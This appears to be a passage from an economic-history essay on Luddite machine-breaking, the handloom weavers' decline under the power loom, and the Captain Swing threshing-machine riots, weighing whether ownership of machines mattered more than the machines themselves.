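Binfield argues that machinery was not the main cause of the anger, since the riots stopped while the machines were still there. This is persuasive for Nottinghamshire, but less so for the croppers. Their attacks on mills largely stopped in the spring, before the government withdrew the Orders in Council, because those that remained were heavily fortified. The small masters had not yet dared to put their frames back. The hangings came eight months after the last major attack, so they can't have stopped the machine-breaking, though they probably discouraged anyone from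 starting again.

### What became of the croppers

According to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and the number of shears worked by machinery rose from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 shearmen, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work, together more than three-quarters of the trade. By 1820, according to History Home, newer machines had replaced the frames that the Luddites fought over, and cropping, the shearmen's trade, had almost ceased to exist.

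Different owners would probably not have saved the croppers' trade. As a made-up example, suppose a shearing frame lets three workers finish as much cloth as ten croppers, and finishing makes up a tenth of the price of cloth. Ignoring the cost of the frame, the saving is 7 percent of the price. Even if buyers receive all of it, sales would have to more than triple to keep all ten men at work, and a 7 percent discount won't do that. The real figures may differ, but finishing was only one of many stages in making cloth, so cheaper finishing could not lower the price by much.

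Ownership would still have affected who benefited from the saved labour. If the ten croppers had owned the frame together, and the price of finishing had held, each could have worked three-tenths of his old hours for his old income. But a mill like Cartwright's could have charged less, and the croppers would have had to lower their price too. Owning the frame could have made their loss much less severe, but it could not have kept their skill scarce.

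### "Machinery hurtful to Commonality"

Defenders of the Luddites often quote this phrase as proof that they opposed only harmful machines. It comes from a letter, printed in Binfield's edition of Luddite writings, that was sent in spring 1812 to a Mr Smith, a master dresser near Holmfirth. The writer, signing as "Ned Ludd Clerk", told Smith to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" by the end of the following week, or 300 men would come to destroy them and burn his buildings. Raiders did break into a Mr Smith's workshop in that area and smash his frames, and Randall thinks he was probably the same man.

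The rest of the letter is political. The writer blamed "all the Miseries of our Country" on Spencer Perceval's government, and said his men had begun when the Prince Regent decided to keep that government in office. He wrote that they would not lay down their arms until the House of Commons passed an Act "to put down all Machinery hurtful to Commonality" and repealed the law for hanging frame-breakers.

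"Commonality" here means the common people, or the community as a whole. The wording implies that some machinery is not hurtful to them, so the writer judged a machine by what it did to people. The raiders at Honley made a similar distinction when they spared Brook's other shears. Hobsbawm likewise found no particular hostility to machines that left workers no worse off.

But the letter-writer had already applied the test to the shearing frame, and the frame failed however Smith used it. In January the knitters' declaration had threatened frames used to make bad goods or to employ men under the price. A hosier could therefore save his frames by making better goods and paying the full price, while Smith could save his buildings only by giving up the machine. Smith was probably a small employer under pressure from larger ones, but the writer made no allowance for that. In April another letter-writer,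 who threatened to burn a Stockport cotton factory over its machines, promised to destroy them "Let Who Will be the Owners".

The phrase applies only to machinery that harms the community, but the letter as a whole condemns the shearing frame outright. The letter supports the idea that the public should judge machines by their effects more than the idea that the trouble lies in who owns them.

### A privileged minority?

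The letter also assumes that what hurt the croppers hurt everyone, and critics of the Luddites have their best argument against this assumption. Richard Jones, a Cambridge historian who studied the Yorkshire trials, describes the Luddites in University of Cambridge (2012) as "elite craftspeople" rather than downtrodden labourers. He estimates that the movement never had more than a couple of thousand members in a textile industry that employed a million people. He also says that croppers, after seven years' apprenticeship, tended to feel that the world owed them a living. In History Today he adds that the new machines made cloth more accessible to ordinary people and freed workers for other industries.

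SE Gyges, in *Against the Luddites*, calls the movement a defence of "guild privilege, male supremacy, and craft hierarchy". Gyges argues that the machines opened well-paid trades to unskilled men, women and children, and that the Luddites wanted to keep these workers out. Gyges also accuses the Luddites of beating women in the streets.

The accusation that the Luddites beat women is wrong, or at least the essay gives no evidence for it. Its cases come from Scotland. Cotton spinners in Glasgow attacked women hired by James Dunlop and Sons and killed the mother of one of them. Male spinners in nearby Calton attacked women spinners in 1833, twenty years after the York hangings. In the only case from the Luddites' time, Calton weavers, who were not Luddites, resolved in 1810 to bar new female apprentices from outside their own families, which was exclusion but not violence.

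The Luddites' record on women is mixed. Nottinghamshire raiders broke some frames because women worked them, and the knitters' complaints about colts were complaints about open entry to the trade. After breaking Clement Dyson's frame, Yorkshire raiders told him that if he fired at them, his wife and children would be corpses in ten minutes. But in April 1812 two men shot and wounded the Nottingham hosier William Trentham after he reportedly cut the wages of two women and sneered that they should "tell Ned Ludd". Nobody caught the gunmen, so their motive is a guess, but contemporaries evidently found it believable that Ned Ludd would avenge underpaid women. Women could also lose work to machines, and Horn cites the historian Maxine Berg's finding that this displacement was a crucial source of hostility to machinery in the 1730s and 1770s.

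Jones's numbers are less damaging than they look, because few people join a movement that can get them hanged. Neither of the men who died at Rawfolds worked in the woollen trade. For months nobody in the district gave the authorities a name, despite a reward of 500 guineas offered since the first raids. Many people with no privilege to defend seem to have sided with the croppers.

The point about restricted entry is still a problem for the control argument, because control by the workers in a trade is not the same as control by the public. If the croppers had controlled the frames, they would probably have kept them out of the trade, and buyers of cloth and less skilled workers would have gained later or not at all.

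### Marx's judgement and the replies

Gyges does not reject the control argument. The essay ends by recommending that society change who owns the machines instead of smashing them, and it cites Karl Marx against the Luddites. In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn "to distinguish between machinery and its employment by capital", and so to attack the form of society instead of its tools. This is an early, strong form of the control argument, which many writers today credit the Luddites with inventing, though Marx thought they had failed to grasp it.

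Thompson replies that the croppers knew what form of society they were up against. He placed Luddism at the "crisis-point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", when Parliament was replacing the old protections with free markets against the will of the people those protections had covered. On this reading, the frame was the nearest part of a policy that the croppers had already fought for years through lawyers and petitions. Randall agrees that they were defending what they took to be constitutional rights. He adds that after 1809 the large Yorkshire owners no longer had any reason to negotiate, so by 1812 the croppers had no option left but direct action.

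This answers the charge that the croppers were confused. The Holmfirth letter also supports this answer, since its writer blamed ministers and asked for an Act of Parliament. It does less to answer Marx's other complaint, about the croppers' aim, because in 1812, as in the years before repeal, they mainly wanted Parliament to stop the machines from running.

Thompson reports that around this time people were proposing to bring in the machinery gradually while finding other work for the displaced men, or to tax machine-dressed cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on the unemployed. Under such a tax the frames would keep running, and the dispute would be over the proceeds. These proposals were made before Marx was born, yet he thought workers of this period had still to learn the distinction between a machine and the use of its proceeds.

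## Power looms and handloom weavers, 1780–1840

The croppers were a small trade. Thompson's figures cover 3,378 of them, while Acemoglu and Johnson put the number of cotton handloom weavers at about 212,000 in 1813. By 1850 only about 40,000 were left. Acemoglu and Johnson base their case against the productivity bandwagon largely on what happened to these weavers. The weavers are also a hard test for the control argument, because they gained a great deal from machines that other people owned before they lost nearly everything to the power loom, which other people also owned.

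### How cheap yarn enriched the weavers

Spinners turn raw cotton into yarn, and weavers turn yarn into cloth. Acemoglu and Johnson report that early in the eighteenth century, hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Machines cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780 and 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but weavers still had to work by hand, so merchants competed for them.

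In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that the number of handloom weavers in cotton rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70 percent as much as a building labourer. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned on average 93 percent more than they would have at that ratio. Some reportedly made 40 shillings in a four-day week.

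Factory spinning put hand spinners out of work. By Allen's account, the wool trade employed most of the country's women in 1770, and when factories took over spinning, farm labourers' families lost the wives' earnings. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett blamed machinery for the misery of a Gloucestershire village whose women had once spun for the blanket makers of Witney. Neither the spinners nor the weavers owned the new machines, but the weavers did well because the machines supplied their yarn, while the spinners lost their work to them.

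### Small jennies and large ones

Lancashire workers had tried to stop factory spinning before the boom began. The spinning jenny was a hand-worked machine that spun many threads at once. Hobsbawm records that the rioters of 1778–1780 spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed larger ones, which suited only factories. Around Blackburn in 1779, according to History Cooperative, they also demolished every carding engine, which prepared cotton for spinning, and other machines that ran on water or horse power. Navickas identifies the Blackburn crowd as cotton weavers and notes that rioters also destroyed water-frames at Richard Arkwright's works at Chorley.

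Hobsbawm sees the rioters' choice of machines as deliberate resistance to the machine "in the hands of the capitalist", though he warns against reading too much into it. The rioters seem to have distinguished machines by who could own them, which fits the argument that control matters more than the technology. But they judged this by counting spindles, because a jenny's size largely determined who would own it.

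The Blackburn weavers' attacks on spinning factories look misjudged in hindsight. Factory spinning spread anyway, and it raised weavers' pay for a generation. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, found no further attempts to stop it after 1779, because expanding trade soon absorbed the people it displaced. If the weavers had succeeded in limiting spinning machines to 24 spindles each, there would have been less cheap yarn and probably a smaller boom in weaving.

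### A slow machine that ran for long hours

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, thought of mechanising weaving in 1784 after dining with some men from Manchester. He was partly inspired by a chess-playing automaton then on show in London, which turned out to be a fraud. His first loom needed two men to work it. He spent about £30,000 on the project but never produced a profitable loom.

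The power loom that William Horrocks of Stockport patented in 1802 averaged 35 picks, or passes of the shuttle, per minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. Allen gives three reasons why mill owners could still profit from it. They ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. They hired women, who earned less than handloom weavers. A new dressing machine, which stiffened the yarn with flour before it went on the loom, let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms.

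Factory owners could set the hours and use cheaper labour because they controlled the workplace. Allen connects this to the economist Stephen Marglin's thesis that factories beat home workers because owners could dictate the length and pace of the working day. If that is right, control helped make the first power looms profitable. Control mattered less as the looms improved. Their average speed reached about 65 picks a minute by 1820, 76 with Richard Roberts's design of 1822, 130 in 1842 and 200 by 1860.

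Historians disagree about how much more productive power looms were than handlooms by the mid-1820s. David Landes, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, put the advantage at up to 7½ to 1, and thought one boy on two power looms could do as much as fifteen cottage weavers. By Allen's speeds, a weaver and an assistant on two of Roberts's looms made roughly three times as much cloth in a day as one good handloom weaver. The higher figures may compare the best mills with ordinary weavers. The gap certainly became very large later. Bessen calculates in *More/Better Machines* that an American weaver in 1902, minding seven or eight looms, made over 25 times as much cloth an hour as one in 1802.

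Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity brought the power loom into use. At the prices of 1800–1817, a standard piece of printing cloth sold for about 300 pence. With a dressing machine, a power loom could match that price at 33 picks per minute, just under the speed Horrocks achieved. If weavers had still earned only 70 percent of a labourer's wage, the piece would have cost 245 pence, and the loom would have needed about 70 picks per minute to compete. Inventors reached that speed some twenty years later, partly by learning from looms already in use. Allen concludes that without the weavers' prosperity, perhaps nobody would have paid to develop the loom.

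He finds support in Ulster, where weavers still made linen by hand in the 1840s, although cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave it. Labour there cost about a shilling a day. After the Famine cut the labour supply, wages rose and power weaving spread quickly. This fits a mild form of the claim that owners' interests affect which machines people build, since Ulster's employers only had to compare the costs of hand and power weaving, whether or not they wanted weaker workers.

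### How much of the fall did the loom cause?

The table combines Acemoglu and Johnson's series for pay and employment with Allen's estimates of how much cotton cloth came from power looms. Pay is in old pence.

| Year | Handloom weaver's weekly pay | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Power looms' share of cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1812–13 | – | 212,000 | 2,400 | 1% |
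| 1820 | 99 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 75 (in 1830) | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |

Weavers' pay fell by 59 percent in fourteen years, while pay in cotton factories stayed near 120 pence. Food prices did not fall as far. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers were petitioning for help at the time and may have exaggerated, but the Hammonds found unsympathetic witnesses who described the same collapse.

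The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's 2026 paper *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* attributes the collapse in handloom weavers' earnings to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820, but the dates don't fit well. Muslin piece rates at Bolton were falling from 1800, when Horrocks had about fifty looms. A weaving family of six near Colne could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 24 in 1817. In 1820 handloom weavers still made nine-tenths of the cloth.

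Power looms could still have hurt weavers more than the looms' tenth of the market suggests, because the weaver was paid from what was left of the cloth's price after the cost of yarn. In Allen's example, the cloth sold for 300 pence and the yarn cost 189, leaving 111 for the weaver and the merchant. If competition from the mills lowered the price of cloth by a tenth and yarn cost the same, 81 pence would remain, a drop of 27 percent. This might explain a good part of the fall by 1820, but it can't explain much in 1812, when the looms' share was one percent.

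Easy entry into the trade probably explains more of the fall in weavers' rates. Duncan Bythell, whose 1969 history of the handloom weavers Acemoglu and Johnson rely on, describes a trade that people could learn quickly and practise cheaply at home. High pay drew in thousands, including former spinners. Cotton weavers had no apprenticeship like the croppers' to keep newcomers out. As rates fell, weavers also seem to have worked longer, perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day by the 1830s, which put more cloth on the market.

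The war also hurt the cotton trade by closing markets, as it had hurt the stocking knitters. Peace brought a different problem. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo argued in general terms that when a war ends, the men it employed compete for other work and drive down wages. The halving of pay near Colne between 1814 and 1817 fits this explanation better than one based on the number of looms.

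Few weavers left the trade. Landes blamed their obstinate love of independence, and Thompson described the home life they stood to lose, in which children wound bobbins and the family could talk and sing at work. But they also had few alternatives, since weaving factories employed only 11,000 people in 1820 and no other industry nearby was booming.

After 1820 the power loom becomes the main explanation for the handloom weavers' decline. The number of power looms rose sevenfold in twelve years, and the Colne family's weekly income fell from 23 shillings in 1820 to 12 in 1833. In 1826, when weavers in east Lancashire rose against the power looms, even hand weavers with work could "scarcely obtain a pittance adequate to the support of nature", according to a contemporary statement in The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*. Hobsbawm notes that some merchants and woollen manufacturers in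 Rossendale had opposed power looms too, passing resolutions against them years earlier. Weavers might have recovered from a glut or a slump, as workers had before, but the power loom prevented a recovery.

### "Who is injured by Machinery?"

In March 1812, when power looms wove about one percent of the cloth, a writer signing as "An Old Weaver" defended machinery in a handbill printed in Manchester. The writer told colliers that steam engines needed their coal, and told spinners and weavers that machinery had made four times as many jobs for them. The handbill's argument was that cheaper yarn made cloth cheaper, which increased sales and created more work for everyone. The National Archives' *Fellow Weavers* reproduces the handbill.

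This was a fair account of the past. Allen's figures show that the number of weavers had grown more than fivefold since 1780. But the writer assumed that cheaper weaving would likewise make more work for spinners. It did, though displaced weavers could benefit only by moving into spinning, which machines had already taken over.

He ended with ferrymen who rioted when a new bridge opened over the Thames. Thousands of people saved time and tolls, he wrote, "yet the ferry-men had the impudence" to complain. The comparison weakens his argument, because a bridge does take away a ferryman's living, and he proposed nothing to make up for it. He asked what right the few had to complain when everybody else gained, but the country had 200,000 handloom weavers.

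### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to Ricardo that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument, but by 1821 he accepted a version of it. Between those years he entered Parliament and joined a committee on the relief of the poor. In August 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, killing up to 18, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* The weavers' distress was part of the background to that meeting.

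Acemoglu and Johnson think events in the cotton industry probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery, though they admit nobody has identified when this happened. The evidence is circumstantial. His new chapter, "On Machinery", argues from an invented example and does not discuss the weavers.

A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay a year's wages. His men produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half the men to build a machine.

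| | Usual year | Year of building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | – | £7,500 | – |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year, he owns a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He consumes £2,000 of the goods as usual, which leaves £5,500 to pay wages. His capital is still £20,000, but more of it is now in machinery, so he can employ only 42 percent as many workers as before. Each year they must produce £7,500, enough to replace their wages and give him his £2,000, which is about 18 percent more per worker than before.

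Ricardo argued that the owner has no reason to care whether total output is £3,000 or £15,000, so long as his own part of it is no smaller. If the machine increases that part even slightly, the owner will use it. Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error".

Ownership matters a good deal in this example, more than Ricardo noted. If the workers owned the business together, they would be choosing between £15,000 of goods a year without the machine and £7,500 with it. They would reject it unless the people it freed had other useful work or very much wanted the time off. A capitalist and a workers' cooperative could therefore both calculate correctly and reach opposite decisions about the same machine.

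Ricardo noted that his argument assumed a sudden invention, whereas machinery arrives gradually and owners mostly pay for it from new savings rather than from wages. He added that cheaper goods make saving easier, which in time creates new demand for labour. He also thought it unsafe for a country to discourage machinery, because capital would go abroad and take with it all the jobs it supported. The mechanism he described differs from what happened in weaving, where workers suffered because a machine took over their task, not because mill owners had spent the wage bill on building it.

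### The same problem in modern terms

Economists now often think of production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Allen uses a model of this kind, by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, to interpret the weavers' story. In a simplified version, all tasks are equally important, in the sense that each receives the same share of spending. If workers do a share *s* of the tasks, *s* is also the labour share. With total output *Y* and *L* workers, the rule from the bakery becomes

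wage = *sY*/*L*

Suppose 100 workers do 60 percent of the tasks and receive the same share of output, which is worth £10,000 a week. Each earns £60. Machines then take over some of the work, so the workers' share of the tasks, *s*, falls to 0.5, and output rises by 10 percent to £11,000. Each worker now earns £55, about 8 percent less. Output would have to rise by 20 percent, to £12,000, to keep the wage at £60, because half of £12,000 equals 60 percent of £10,000.

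On this view, the worrying machines are those that replace many people and save little money. Horrocks's loom came close to this, since it could make cloth only slightly more cheaply than a handloom. A machine that made cloth almost free would have put weavers out of work faster, but it would also have left everyone else with more to spend.

New tasks have the opposite effect. If people find enough new work to bring *s* back to 0.6 while output stays at £11,000, the wage rises to £66. In the full model, as Allen explains, low wages encourage firms to invent tasks that use labour, so the economy tends to correct itself, though this may take longer than a working life.

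The formula gives the same wage whoever owns the machines, but ownership decides who gets the rest of the income. In the example, the owners' income rises from £4,000 to £5,500. If the 100 workers owned the machines equally, each one's weekly income from wages and profit would rise 10 percent, from £100 to £110, while a worker without property would lose 8 percent. The formula leaves out bargaining because it assumes that competition sets the wage. A strong union might get more than *sY*/*L*, and employers who agree not to poach each other's workers might pay less.

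### Engels' pause

The weavers were an extreme case, but the wages of British workers in general also lagged behind output. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to around half, and capital's share more than doubled.

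Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce. Profits rose, owners saved part of them, and by the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for wages to grow along with output. Population growth made the shortage worse, and when Allen removes it from his simulation, the pause in wage growth almost disappears. His model has no unions or votes, yet it reproduces the shift to rising wages. This counts against a political explanation, though not decisively, since Allen fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860.

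Gregory Clark disputes the wage figures. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), he used building workers' wages to argue that real wages had no trend before 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson report that real wages rose by 51 percent between 1815 and 1851 in his later series, against 25 percent in Allen's. Clark and Allen largely agree about money wages but disagree about the price of bread. Clark inferred it from the price of wheat because he suspected that loaves had got worse, while Allen used recorded prices for a loaf whose quality the law defined. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen accepts some of Clark's changes to the price index as improvements but concludes that many others made it worse.

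Acemoglu and Johnson reasonably side with Allen, because he has direct evidence about bread. But the dispute is about when wages began to rise, which optimists usually date to the 1810s or 1820s and pessimists to the 1840s or 1850s, according to Econlib. The handloom weavers' real pay fell steeply between 1806 and 1820 on either man's prices.

Nicholas Crafts offers a different objection, which the think tank ITIF (2020) summarises. Between 1770 and 1820 wages rose by 12 percent and output per worker by only 16 percent, so workers gained little mainly because output grew little. This depends on the dates, because a period that starts in 1770 averages two different trends. In Allen's figures, wages grew a little faster than output per worker before 1800, but between 1800 and 1830 they did not grow at all, while output per worker rose by about a fifth. The wage figures are also somewhat uncertain,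 because historians often know what a day's work paid but not how many days people worked. *Unreal wages?* uses payments to workers hired by the year and finds that earlier estimates for the Industrial Revolution were too low.

Everyone in this debate accepts that workers were better off by 1900, but that was too late for the handloom weavers. A weaver who was twenty in 1806 was fifty-four in 1840, when wages were only beginning to catch up by Allen's figures. This supports Mokyr and colleagues' remark about the average working life. They also thought the poor quality of factory work was a bigger problem than a shortage of work, and wages do not measure that quality.

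### Could votes and unions have saved the weavers?

Acemoglu and Johnson's two conditions for shared gains are new demand for labour and enough power for workers to claim their part. Spinning machines met the first condition by creating work for weavers, but the power loom created far fewer jobs, in tending and repairing looms, than it destroyed. Workers also lacked the power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. The government also allowed cotton employers to agree not to hire workers who had quit a neighbouring mill.

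In the second half of the nineteenth century, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, while workers won votes and stronger unions. Acemoglu and Johnson think both changes were necessary for wages to improve, but because they happened at the same time, it is unclear from the rise in wages how much each contributed.

Around 1770, weavers, farm labourers and building labourers in Lancashire earned similar amounts. By the middle of the nineteenth century, a building labourer earned three or four times as much as a handloom weaver, by Allen's estimate. Building labourers had no more political power than weavers, but no machine had taken over their work. This is limited evidence that mechanization explains which workers lost better than political power does.

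Having more power might still have softened the handweavers' loss, but the obvious remedy, having Parliament fix handloom rates at the level of the boom years, would have failed. By Allen's figures, a piece of cloth that would have cost 300 pence to make by hand at those rates could be made for 245 pence or less in mills with Roberts's loom. Handmade cloth would have been at least 22 percent more expensive, and buyers would have switched to the mills sooner. Higher pay for handweavers would also have made it more profitable to replace them, as it had the first time. Parliament could have restricted the looms as well, but cotton made up 42 percent of British exports in 1814–16, and foreign customers did not have to pay more. Ricardo's warning about capital going abroad applies fairly strongly here.

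Paying the weavers directly would have been more practical. Raising the pay of 240,000 weavers from 99 pence a week back to 240 would have cost about £7 million a year in 1820, more than a third of the value of the country's cotton exports a few years earlier. Matching ordinary factory pay of 124 pence would have cost about £1.25 million. A Parliament that weavers had helped to elect might have paid the smaller sum, at least for a time. The money would have compensated them for losing their trade but would not have saved it.

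Unions had more to win inside the mills, where the workers ran the machines. The average loom doubled in speed between 1820 and 1842, yet factory workers' real pay rose little from about 1820 to 1850. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the mid-nineteenth. Allen argues that wages could not have risen in line with productivity, because profits paid for the investment on which later wages depended. But he assumes in his model that only property owners save. Workers could have done so instead if they had owned shares in the mills, or the state could have taxed profits and invested the money.

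Control of the looms could also have changed how people worked. In Coventry in the 1850s, silk-ribbon weavers kept power looms in their own cottages, driven by a shared steam engine. The looms did not require a factory owner who set the hours. But Allen notes that this arrangement cost more than a factory, so weavers who wanted independence would have had to accept lower pay or find customers willing to pay more.

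## Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots, 1830–1832

The last great wave of English machine-breaking took place on farms. In the autumn of 1830, labourers destroyed hundreds of threshing machines, mostly in the south and east, and burned barns and hayricks. Farmers used much the same machine in hundreds of villages, but the villages differed in other ways, such as whether labourers still had common land to use or lived within reach of a growing town. This makes the riots useful for testing the argument that control and ownership of technology matter more than the technology itself.

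### Winter work

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Doing it by hand with a flail was hard work, but it gave labourers employment in months when farms had little other work to offer. Clark estimates that threshing supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury said his parish had 23 barns and no machines, and at least fifteen men could expect to thresh there until May.

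Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but the early ones were expensive and unreliable, and farmers bought few before 1810. Wartime recruitment probably encouraged farmers to buy more. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2022), in *Fighting for Growth*, find that farmers and manufacturers adopted more labour-saving machines where the armed forces had taken more men. When the wars ended, the men came home to villages that needed less of their labour.

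Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, estimate that a worker with a horse-powered machine threshed about five times as much wheat as one with a flail, and a worker with a water-powered machine ten times as much. They base these estimates on old farm surveys, with usable figures for 24 horse-powered machines and only three water-powered ones.

If a labourer earned half his winter income by threshing, a horse-powered machine that did the job with a fifth of the labour would cut his total winter income by 40 percent unless he found other work. He could lose more, because farmers often gave the remaining work to women and boys.

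The measured effect on unemployment is smaller than this suggests. In the parishes that answered an official inquiry published in 1834, unemployment averaged 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and the gap was about two points wider where Caprettini and Voth found a threshing machine. (Their published article gives these figures as winter unemployment rates, but its summary table puts the average winter rate at 12.8 percent.) The inquiry came after the riots, when many machines had already been broken up, so it may understate the machines' effect.

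### Captain Swing

Labourers disliked the machines from the start. In 1791 a farmer named Patterson installed one at Wimbledon, then a country parish, and offered to thresh his neighbours' crops as well. According to Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, local men threatened the machine, and people expected somebody to set fire to it. But threshing machines then worked for decades in many places without collective attack.

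The harvest of 1830 was poor, the weather was bad, and labourers faced a hard winter. The riots began in Kent in late August and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents. Farmers received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", who, like Ned Ludd, was imaginary. Labourers often asked a farmer to destroy his own machine and broke it themselves if he refused. They had attacked 514 threshing machines by the end of the year.

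Only about one incident in six was an attack on a threshing machine. Labourers also demanded higher wages and drove out overseers of the poor, the officials who ran parish relief. Mokyr and colleagues think historians have greatly exaggerated the role of fear of machines. Others have blamed Irish migrant labour, the failings of parish relief, or news of the July 1830 revolution in France.

### Finding the machines

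Caprettini and Voth wanted to test whether threshing machines contributed to the riots. Nobody had kept a list of where the machines were, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, printed between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". Most of the useful advertisements offered a farm for sale or rent and listed the machine among its equipment. Caprettini and Voth found 549 such advertisements from 466 parishes and added the machines recorded in the county farm surveys.

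About 500 of the 9,674 parishes in the data had a recorded threshing machine. The chance of at least one riot between 1830 and 1832 was 26.1 percent in those parishes and 13.6 percent in the rest. Parishes with a recorded machine also had more riots of other kinds, such as arson, so the link does not exist only because machine-breaking requires a machine.

These figures also imply that about nine in ten of the parishes with riots had no recorded machine. Many of them may still have had one, because the record has large gaps. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them.

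### What the soil adds

A simple comparison of parishes can understate or overstate the effect of threshing machines. A farmer who feared his labourers might not have dared to buy one, which would hide some of the effect. A hard employer might have bought a machine and also paid badly, and then the machine would get the blame for his low wages.

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for an instrument, meaning something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other influence on riots. They chose heavy clay soil, which did not depend on how discontented labourers were. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, which English farmers found hard to grow on clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines.

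Compared with an otherwise similar parish with no clay, a parish entirely on clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. If clay affected riots only through machines, the effect of one machine is the second number divided by the first:

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine

The simple comparison gives 0.39 riots per machine. The estimate of 6.4 can't be taken literally, because few parishes had as many as three riots. Much of the difference probably comes from machines missing from the record. If the record includes only about one machine in nine, as the 320 attacked parishes suggest, the estimate should be divided by nine, which lowers it to about 0.7 riots per machine.

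Riots also spread from village to village. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, calculate that one extra riot led on average to about three more elsewhere. Neighbouring parishes often share the same soil, so the estimate of the machines' effect may include riots that spread from nearby parishes.

The method fails if clay affected riots in some way other than through threshing machines, and wheat farming is the most obvious possibility. A wheat farm needs many workers at harvest and few in winter, so its labourers might have been poor and angry in November even without a machine. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, who did not measure machines, find that parishes in cereal-growing counties had 0.11 more riots than those in dairy counties, a difference of about half the average for all parishes.

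Caprettini and Voth have a fairly good reply. Parishes with more and less clay were alike in population density, the share of people working on the land, spending on the poor, and unrest before 1830. They calculate that the machines' effect would remain statistically significant unless other effects of clay accounted for about three-quarters of the soil's influence on riots. *Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018), a brief on an earlier version of the study, also reports that within similar farming areas riots were more common where rivers could drive machinery. Wheat alone would not explain that, though the published article no longer uses the river evidence. The machines very probably caused some of the riots, but how many is much less certain.

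### Common land and nearby towns

The finding that bears most on the control argument comes from splitting the parishes into halves, by their distance from the nearest of fifteen manufacturing centres and by how much common land landowners had enclosed. Caprettini and Voth (2019), in *Rage Against the Machines*, the last draft before publication, give these figures:

| Parishes | Extra riots for each recorded machine |
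|---|---|
| Far from a manufacturing centre | 0.54 |
| Nearer to one | 0.17 |
| More enclosure | 0.62 |
| Less enclosure | 0.22 |

A threshing machine was associated with about three times as many additional riots where labourers had fewer alternatives. Common land probably helped labourers, as it had helped the Nottinghamshire knitters, and those near Leeds or Manchester could leave. Parish relief may also have helped, since the 2018 brief reports a weaker link between machines and unrest where relief was more generous.

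Caprettini and Voth rightly call the splits suggestive. The soil method is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time, so the splits are simple comparisons with all the problems described above. The enclosure figures are also rough, because they exist only for whole districts and Caprettini and Voth had to estimate how much of the enclosure had happened in time to matter.

The averages don't suggest that property and jobs mattered more than the machine. Parishes far from the manufacturing centres and parishes nearer to them both averaged 0.31 riots. Parishes with more enclosure averaged 0.38 riots, against 0.31 for those with less, a much smaller difference than the one associated with a threshing machine. Aidt and Leon-Ablan find no link between enclosure and riots once they allow for other local conditions, although riots spread more easily into parishes that had been enclosed. Randall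 notes that Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard history of the riots, had already criticised earlier historians for taking enclosure's effect on labourers for granted.

Labourers with little other work available seem to have reacted more strongly to a threshing machine or to a riot in the next village, though the lack of work does not seem to have caused riots by itself. Machines were associated with somewhat more riots even near towns, where other work was easier to find.

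Riots are also an imperfect measure of harm. A man who lost his winter threshing to a machine and moved to a Lancashire mill did not riot, and the study doesn't show whether he ended up better or worse off.

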